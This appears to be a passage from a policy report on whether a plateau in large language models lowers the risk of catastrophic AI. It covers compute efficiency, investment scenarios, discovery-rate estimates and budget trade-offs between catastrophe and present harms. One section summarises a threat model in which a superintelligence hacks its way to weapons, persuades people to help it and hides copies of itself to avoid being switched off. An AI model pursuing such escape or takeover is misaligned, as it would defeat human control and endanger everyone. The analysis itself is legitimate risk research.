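Researchers have mostly improved their methods for training language models while also using more computation, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. An earlier estimate was that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most of the changes they tested each saved less than half the computation. Even with estimates from other research for changes they couldn't test, the improvements together made small models less than 100 times more efficient to train.

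The explanation they propose is that some improvements become more valuable as models grow. They compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the type of network that language researchers favoured before 2017. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed about an eighth of the computation. To reach a better level, it needed only a 29th. This happens when the error of the new method falls faster as computation increases. If the old method's error is proportional to *C*^(−*b*) and the new method's to *C*^(−*b*′), the new method is more efficient by a factor proportional to

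*C*^(1 − *b*/*b*′).

If *b* equals *b*′, the advantage is the same at every scale. If *b* is 80% of *b*′, the advantage grows tenfold for each 100,000-fold increase in computation.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating to a typical notable model of 2023, that switching to transformers made training 352 times more efficient. A better balance between model size and the amount of data made it another 3.7 times more efficient. Together these two changes account for 88% of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many.

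If successors behave the same way, a very good method could look mediocre in a small experiment. This counts against Byrnes's small team, which might abandon the right idea because it lacked the chips to see its advantage. Large laboratories would be better placed because they could test many candidates at full size after a plateau.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to illustrate the problem. In it, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is the computation used for training. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising *A* to 1,000 leaves it at 100 unless *T* rises too. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because companies kept giving them more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that work well on a fixed budget, and past experience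 would be a poor guide to what they found.

AI laboratories already use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% respectively. These estimates cover only three companies, have large margins of error, and don't separate work on radical ideas from routine tuning.

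If final training is a tenth of the total cost, a start-up that can just afford one large training run could not afford to develop the model. A successor that costs $225 million to train would cost more than $2 billion to develop, about twice what AMI has raised. A large laboratory could easily afford this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, 1% of which would be $500 million.

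It is less clear whether a rich laboratory would gamble on new ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that laboratories with fewer chips are more eager to try risky ideas that might save computation, while rich ones tend to stay with proven methods because a failed run costs them much more. After a plateau, the proven methods would no longer work, so this reason for caution would be much weaker.

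### The case that the money would disappear

The strongest objection to expecting a quick successor to large language models is that a plateau could end the investment boom that pays for the search for one. After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend a combined $725 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, 77% more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, as Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported.

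The companies that sell language models bring in much less. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. Reuters, also relying on a source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July. Together that is less than a fifth of the four companies' planned spending. (The comparison is crude, because the four also earn money from advertising and cloud services, and a data centre lasts for years.)

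Some of the spending relies on debt. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and Meta sold $30 billion the following month. Lenders expect repayment whether or not anyone builds AGI. Chips also lose value fast, although companies disagree about how fast. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the working life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half. If 60% of the $725 billion goes on equipment that lasts five years, the owners must earn back $87 billion a year to cover the cost of equipment bought in 2026 alone.

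If investors stopped believing that language models will become AGI, companies would cancel data centres, laboratories would cut research that wouldn't soon make money, and some borrowers would fail. Researchers would lose their jobs and their access to chips. If good methods stand out only at large scale, the remaining researchers would find it harder to recognise one. Investors who had just lost heavily on one promise of AGI wouldn't be eager to fund another, especially if its supporters asked for patience. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun told an audience in April that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

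This argument supports step 3 better than most of its defenders' arguments do, because it explains why the discovery rate might fall just when people needed a successor to large language models. It works best against Alexander, whose case depends on rich laboratories immediately starting to look for one.

How much would carry over depends on the kind of plateau. In the kind Byrnes describes, models would keep earning revenue, so investors who wanted AGI might leave while those who wanted a profitable software business stayed. Investment could also collapse without a plateau, if companies borrowed too much to build data centres for models that were still improving.

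Researchers would still make some discoveries if AI lost most of its funding. Google's researchers invented the transformer in 2017, when companies spent a small fraction of what they spend on AI now. Even if the field shrank by 90%, it would still have chips and methods that nobody had in 2017.

### If investors move, and if they leave

Investors have put some money into other methods, including $1.03 billion into AMI. FutureSearch records that World Labs, which also builds world models, rose in value from about $1 billion to $5 billion. Safe Superintelligence rose from $5 billion to $32 billion in under a year, but it is so secretive about its methods that it can't be counted as a bet against language models. Brown University thinks investors "seem to be coming around" to LeCun's view, but AMI's funding is only 0.14% of the $725 billion. Investors also made these investments during a boom,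 and nobody knows whether they would do so after a crash. A separate fund-raising effort of LeCun's collapsed in July 2026.

But a successor may not need much money at first. AMI's funding could support a team of 30 to 50 people for years. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that taking the right method from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years. A team of AMI's size could do that in a year. If he is right, the discovery would be less likely if investors withdrew, but development from there to superintelligence would not be slower.

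If investors pulled out, the chips would remain, as fibre-optic cables did after the dot-com crash, when telecoms companies went bankrupt and other firms bought their cables cheaply. Some owners of AI hardware already rent it out. SpaceX, for example, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A chip that draws about a kilowatt, including cooling, uses roughly ten cents of electricity an hour, so an owner with no better customer could rent it out for far less than $2 an hour. If the renter paid only for electricity, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $11 million.

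Chips don't last for decades as fibre-optic cable does. If owners scrapped a fifth of their remaining chips each year and bought no more, about a third would be left after five years. That would still be plenty for any method in the first three rows of the cost table, but it wouldn't help with the fourth.

Someone who expected a 2% discovery rate before considering money might therefore adjust it in one of these ways. The table again covers ten years and assumes a plateau, and the rates are only guesses.

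| After the plateau | Discovery rate | Lag | Chance of dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding stays as it was | 2% | 2 years | 15% |
| Much of the money moves to successors | 5% | 1 year | 37% |
| Money leaves, but the successor runs on existing chips | 1% | 2 years | 8% |
| Money leaves, and the successor needs new chips | 1% | 5 years | 5% |

The lag stays at two years in the third row because a convincing demonstration would probably bring investors back. (The fall in the discovery rate overlaps with the effect of researchers leaving the field, so nobody should apply both reductions.)

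If investors leave, a plateau cuts a 50% risk by more than three quarters, and the sceptic is right to call it sharply lower. Someone who can't tell whether investors would move or leave shouldn't use the 15% in the first row as a compromise, because an even chance of the second and third rows gives an average of about 22%. A sceptic would have to be about 84% sure that investors would leave for the average to fall to 12.5%, a cut of three quarters.

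### Signs of a move or a retreat

The price of renting chips would be one of the first things to change, but a fall could simply mean that companies had built too many. Knowing who was renting them would be more informative. The discovery rate would probably be rising if laboratories working on world models or other new methods took up the spare capacity, and falling if data centres stood idle or switched to cheap chatbots.

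The size of training runs and the pace of data centre construction can also change independently. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* observes that companies kept building data centres while the growth of training runs slowed, which left more computing power available for each run. Smaller training runs would therefore be poor evidence of a retreat, and cancelled chip orders or cuts to research budgets would be better. Slower growth in spending might also be weak evidence because, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, AI capital spending is nearly $1 trillion a year and speeding it up further would take dramatic economic change.

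New funding for other methods, especially after language-model companies had lost value, would be the clearest sign that investment was carrying over. FutureSearch's median forecast is that AMI will still be worth $4.5 billion at the end of 2027, partly because it sees about an even chance that the company won't raise money before then. A much higher valuation during a slump in language models would suggest that investors were switching to other methods. If AMI tried to raise money in such a slump and failed, that would support the sceptics' view that investors wouldn't switch.

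## Whether a plateau should move attention to present harms

Even if the first four steps are right, they don't establish step 5, that attention should move from catastrophe to the harms AI already causes. Step 5 also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far spending can reduce the risk, and what else the money could do.

Suppose, for illustration, that $10 million of safety research lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average. If a plateau cuts the risk by 80%, and the benefit of the research falls in proportion, the figure drops to 1,600. The plateau then changes which option saves more lives only if spending the same money on present harms would save between 1,600 and 8,000. Below that range the research saves more with or without a plateau, and above it the spending on present harms does.

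A sceptic could object that nobody can measure a one-in-a-million fall in risk, whereas an auditor can check whether a hiring program still rejects women unfairly. Most present harms don't kill anyone, so comparing them with extinction takes a judgement about values. But that judgement also requires knowing what money spent on each would achieve, and we can learn only part of that from a plateau in language models.

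### The case for moving attention

Brookings argues that resources are increasingly limited, so it approves of policymakers' move away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris AI summit.

El Louadi adds that present harms are observable and governments can act on them. His table lists more than 300 million jobs at risk, though that figure is partly a forecast, and four companies controlling 90% of computing power. He rates our ability to deal with misaligned superintelligence as "near-zero", because nobody can design rules for a machine that doesn't exist. In his view, talk of catastrophe wastes policymakers' attention and lets the dominant companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety, which protects them from antitrust and privacy law.

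A plateau of the kind Byrnes describes would strengthen the case for moving attention to present harms. Models would keep getting better at paid work, and probably at hacking and fraud, without ever becoming AGI. Those harms would therefore grow, but the catastrophe would not occur.

Andrew Ng's remark about Mars is a claim about timing. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* has the original interview, from when he was building AI for the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng said overpopulation on Mars might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now", and he felt the same about AI turning evil. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms", and pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated much worse than people.

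Ng was making a version of the dead-end argument in 2015, about the methods of the day. He was right that the field needed new algorithms. Two years later, researchers introduced an important one, the transformer, as a translation system. It hasn't produced human-level AI, but anyone who had expected a long wait for better translation because it needed a new algorithm would have been wrong.

His claim also became broader over time. In 2016 he told a conference that he didn't object to committees studying killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it", as Fortune (2016) reported. That was only about how he should spend his own time. By the following year he was saying that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the more serious problem of job displacement, according to Stanford GSB (2017). This distraction argument implies that other people shouldn't spend time on such risks either.

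### How long preparation takes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it, because we can't say in advance how long a solution would take. He also thinks the Mars comparison is false, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies spend huge sums trying to build more capable AI. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

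The asteroid is also a poor comparison because it is more predictable. Astronomers could calculate its path, and engineers would know roughly what they had to deflect. Nobody knows what a successor to language models will look like, so some of the preparation can't start yet.

It helps to separate two kinds of preparation. General preparation would be useful for almost any powerful AI, and takes *G* years. Specific preparation depends on the successor's design, and takes *S* years. If dangerous AI arrives *R* years from now, general preparation has to start by year *R* − *G*. Specific preparation can't start until someone demonstrates the successor, which happens only *L* years before the danger, where *L* is the scale-up lag. It therefore finishes in time only if

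*S* ≤ *L*.

The length of the reprieve, *R*, doesn't appear in that condition. If the specific work takes three years (*S*) and the lag is two, people will finish it a year late whether the reprieve lasts five years or fifty. A long reprieve helps only if people use it to shorten *S*, for example by studying designs such as JEPA before those designs work.

Ng would answer that early work is useless, so nothing is lost by waiting. Brookings doesn't go that far, and says that work on today's misaligned models might provide "valuable clues" to the more distant risks. Byrnes is less hopeful about research on how language models in particular behave, for the reasons given earlier. Outside testers, well-protected laboratories and legal protection for whistleblowers depend less on how the AI is designed, so they would help with present systems and with most possible successors.

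People have often used long forecasts as a reason to ignore the problem altogether. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed experts about when superintelligence would arrive, and most chose "more than 25 years". He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts didn't consider superintelligence a threat. His critics replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that his headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

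### When a risk is small enough to ignore

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) wrote *Big bang, low bar* in reply to a *Nature* editorial that called on people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could cause seals in its boosters to fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk nearer 1 in 100.

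For AI that could kill everyone, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, based on the safety of commercial flights, of about one in ten million. Even the largest reductions in this report leave the risk far above that limit. The estimate given earlier was a 5% chance of dangerous AI within ten years if investors left and a successor needed new chips. If such an AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk would be 0.5%, or 50,000 times Price's limit.

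Critics call this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging", because someone could use it to forbid anything by describing a bad enough outcome. Price grants the point for tiny probabilities, but says the ones people claim for AI are far from tiny. His comparison mixes a risk per flight with a risk to the whole species. The principle is still sound, but it settles only whether to take a risk seriously, not how much to spend on it. A government could take catastrophe seriously and spend 5% of the budget on preventing it. Price accepts that limited money forces choices, and thinks this favours having one community work on both kinds of risk.

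### Whether the two concerns compete

If attention to AI catastrophe reduced attention to present harms such as bor unemployment, a plateau would be a good reason to shift some of it back. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this trade-off exists in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

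Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 (3,000, US) | Study 2 (3,000, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800, US) |
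|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would matter | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for multiple tests, the fall just missed significance (*P* = 0.051). The larger third study didn't reproduce it. Its estimate and *P* value imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with at most a small fall. Participants in Study 2 rated one outcome of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them, which may explain part of the difference. In Study 3, people also rated immediate harms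 as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

This is decent evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about job losses, but weak evidence about budgets or laws. A person can rate both kinds of risk highly, but money a ministry spends on one can't be spent on the other. Participants also read five headlines once, while politicians hear from lobbyists for years. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some people to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, and measured support for AI policies, but their article concentrates on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

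Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, look at politics more directly. They reconstruct the distraction argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates, where they argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
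- Politicians write laws for future AI.

They doubt all four. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the worry. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

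These examples are from 2023 and 2024, and they don't measure money or legislators' time. The veto means that present harms took priority on that occasion, but the fight over the bill may still have taken time that legislators could have spent on something else. Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective.

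The Paris summit is another test of whether concern about catastrophe was crowding out attention to present harms. If it was, present harms should have received more attention once policymakers there moved away from catastrophic risk. Brookings welcomes the move but gives no evidence that they did.

Present harms may be the better subject for a campaign, even for someone who mainly fears catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaigner could follow this advice and still spend the research budget on catastrophic risk.

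### Whether people could step in later

Sceptics can also argue that we don't need to act during the reprieve because we will have chances to intervene later. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument as a series of checkpoints. For a catastrophe to happen, people would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let the superintelligence reach weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.

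They have little faith in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, because it could hack its way to weapons, persuade people to help it and hide copies of itself. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system before finishing it and everyone then agrees to stop. They note that no leading laboratory joined the pause the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023.

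Their objection to the later checkpoints relies partly on defining AGI as a machine that far exceeds people at planning and persuasion, which would make it hard to outwit. The first AGI might be much weaker, and for a while people might still be able to switch it off. How long would depend on how quickly it improved.

If large language models plateau, the first working demonstration of a successor would give governments another point at which to reassess their priorities. Until then, they could spend mostly on present harms while keeping plans ready for a successor. This is probably the most sensible version of step 5, but it works only if governments learn of the demonstration. Laboratories can keep a new method secret, as OpenAI did with reasoning models, so governments would at least need laboratories to report such results to them privately.

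### Limits on giant training runs

Byrnes argues in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that whether the pause requested in 2023 was a good idea depends on what the first dangerous AI will be. He thinks a pause in giant training runs is probably good if language models will lead to that AI (his types A and B), maybe good for the broader type C, and probably counterproductive for anything further from language models, where the missing piece is an algorithm. He suspects that scaling and the search for algorithms trade off against each other, so limiting one speeds up the other. Alexander's view in Astral Codex Ten, that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling works, fits this. If he is right, a legal limit on scaling could send them looking for one, just as a natural limit would.

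Byrnes would rather slow the spread of ideas. He asks researchers not to publish anything that could bring transformative AI closer, and asks their managers not to base pay, hiring or promotion on open publications. He doubts this would delay it much. Withholding research would also make it harder for outsiders to notice a successor, which weakens the plan of waiting for a demonstration.

One objection from readers of the post was that better language models speed up programming and research, including research on algorithms, so pausing them would also slow the search for a successor. Byrnes replied that he put AI assistants in the same category as programming libraries and question-and-answer sites. His reply was reasonable in 2023, but Kirgis and colleagues have since found that agents can do a research project's engineering, which makes the objection stronger.

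Another objection was that many people already work on algorithms, so a pause might not add many more. A reader also argued that safety researchers could use the time to study how models work internally. Byrnes worried that politicians look foolish when they prepare for something that turns out to be harmless, which could make a later pause harder to get. The reader thought a pause would be easy to defend if it produced research results. Byrnes still expected a pause to lead to more algorithmic progress on balance, though without "great confidence".

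One commenter thought "LLMs vs not LLMs" was too crude a distinction for choosing measures. Perhaps the same kind of network would reach AGI if developers trained it on a different task. If that required giant training runs, limiting them would still work. A limit might also make laboratories overlook a good method, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that some improvements show their value only at large scale.

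In the earlier model, a 2% discovery rate and a two-year lag gave a 15% chance of dangerous AI within ten years. If a limit raised the discovery rate to 3%, the chance would rise to 22%. If it also added two years to the lag, the chance would be 17%, so the limit would still slightly raise the risk. If it added the two years without changing the discovery rate, the chance would fall to 11%.

### One budget and three reprieves

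As an example with made-up figures, suppose a foundation has $10 million a year to spend on AI and is certain that language models have reached a plateau. General preparation costs $40 million in total, but the field can use at most $4 million of that a year because trained people are scarce. Specific preparation costs $12 million, takes two years, and can start only when someone demonstrates the successor, which happens two years before the danger arrives. The foundation tries to finish both on time and gives whatever is left to present harms.

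| Reprieve | General preparation | Specific preparation | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $4 million a year | $6 million a year in the last two years | $6 million a year for three years, then nothing |
| 20 years | $2 million a year | $6 million a year in the last two years | $8 million a year for 18 years, then $2 million |
| Indefinite, with a 2% discovery rate | $4 million a year for ten years | $6 million a year for two years, once there is a design | $6 million a year for ten years, then $10 million until there is a design |

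With a five-year reprieve, present harms get 36% of the money, and the foundation still finishes only half of the general preparation. If half-finished preparation is useless, the foundation should spend nothing on it and move that money to present harms. If each piece of preparation helps a little, the split in the table is reasonable.

With 20 years, present harms get 74%. The foundation can spread the general preparation thinly because it knows the deadline.

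An indefinite reprieve has no known deadline, and this makes early preparation more valuable. At a discovery rate of 2% a year, the median wait for a successor is 34 years, but the wait could also be very short. If the foundation spends *x* million dollars a year on general preparation, the chance that dangerous AI arrives before it has finished is

1 − 0.98^(40/*x* − 2).

That is 54% if it spends $1 million a year, 30% at $2 million and 15% at $4 million. So it should spend more on preparation in the first ten years than it would with a fixed 20-year reprieve. After that, it can spend everything on present harms until a design appears. If none appears within 20 years, 80% of the money will have gone to present harms.

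A foundation that estimates the discovery rate at only 0.2% could spend $1 million a year on general preparation from the start and the other $9 million on present harms, with a 7% chance of being caught unprepared. But if the true rate were 2%, that chance would be 54%, as above.
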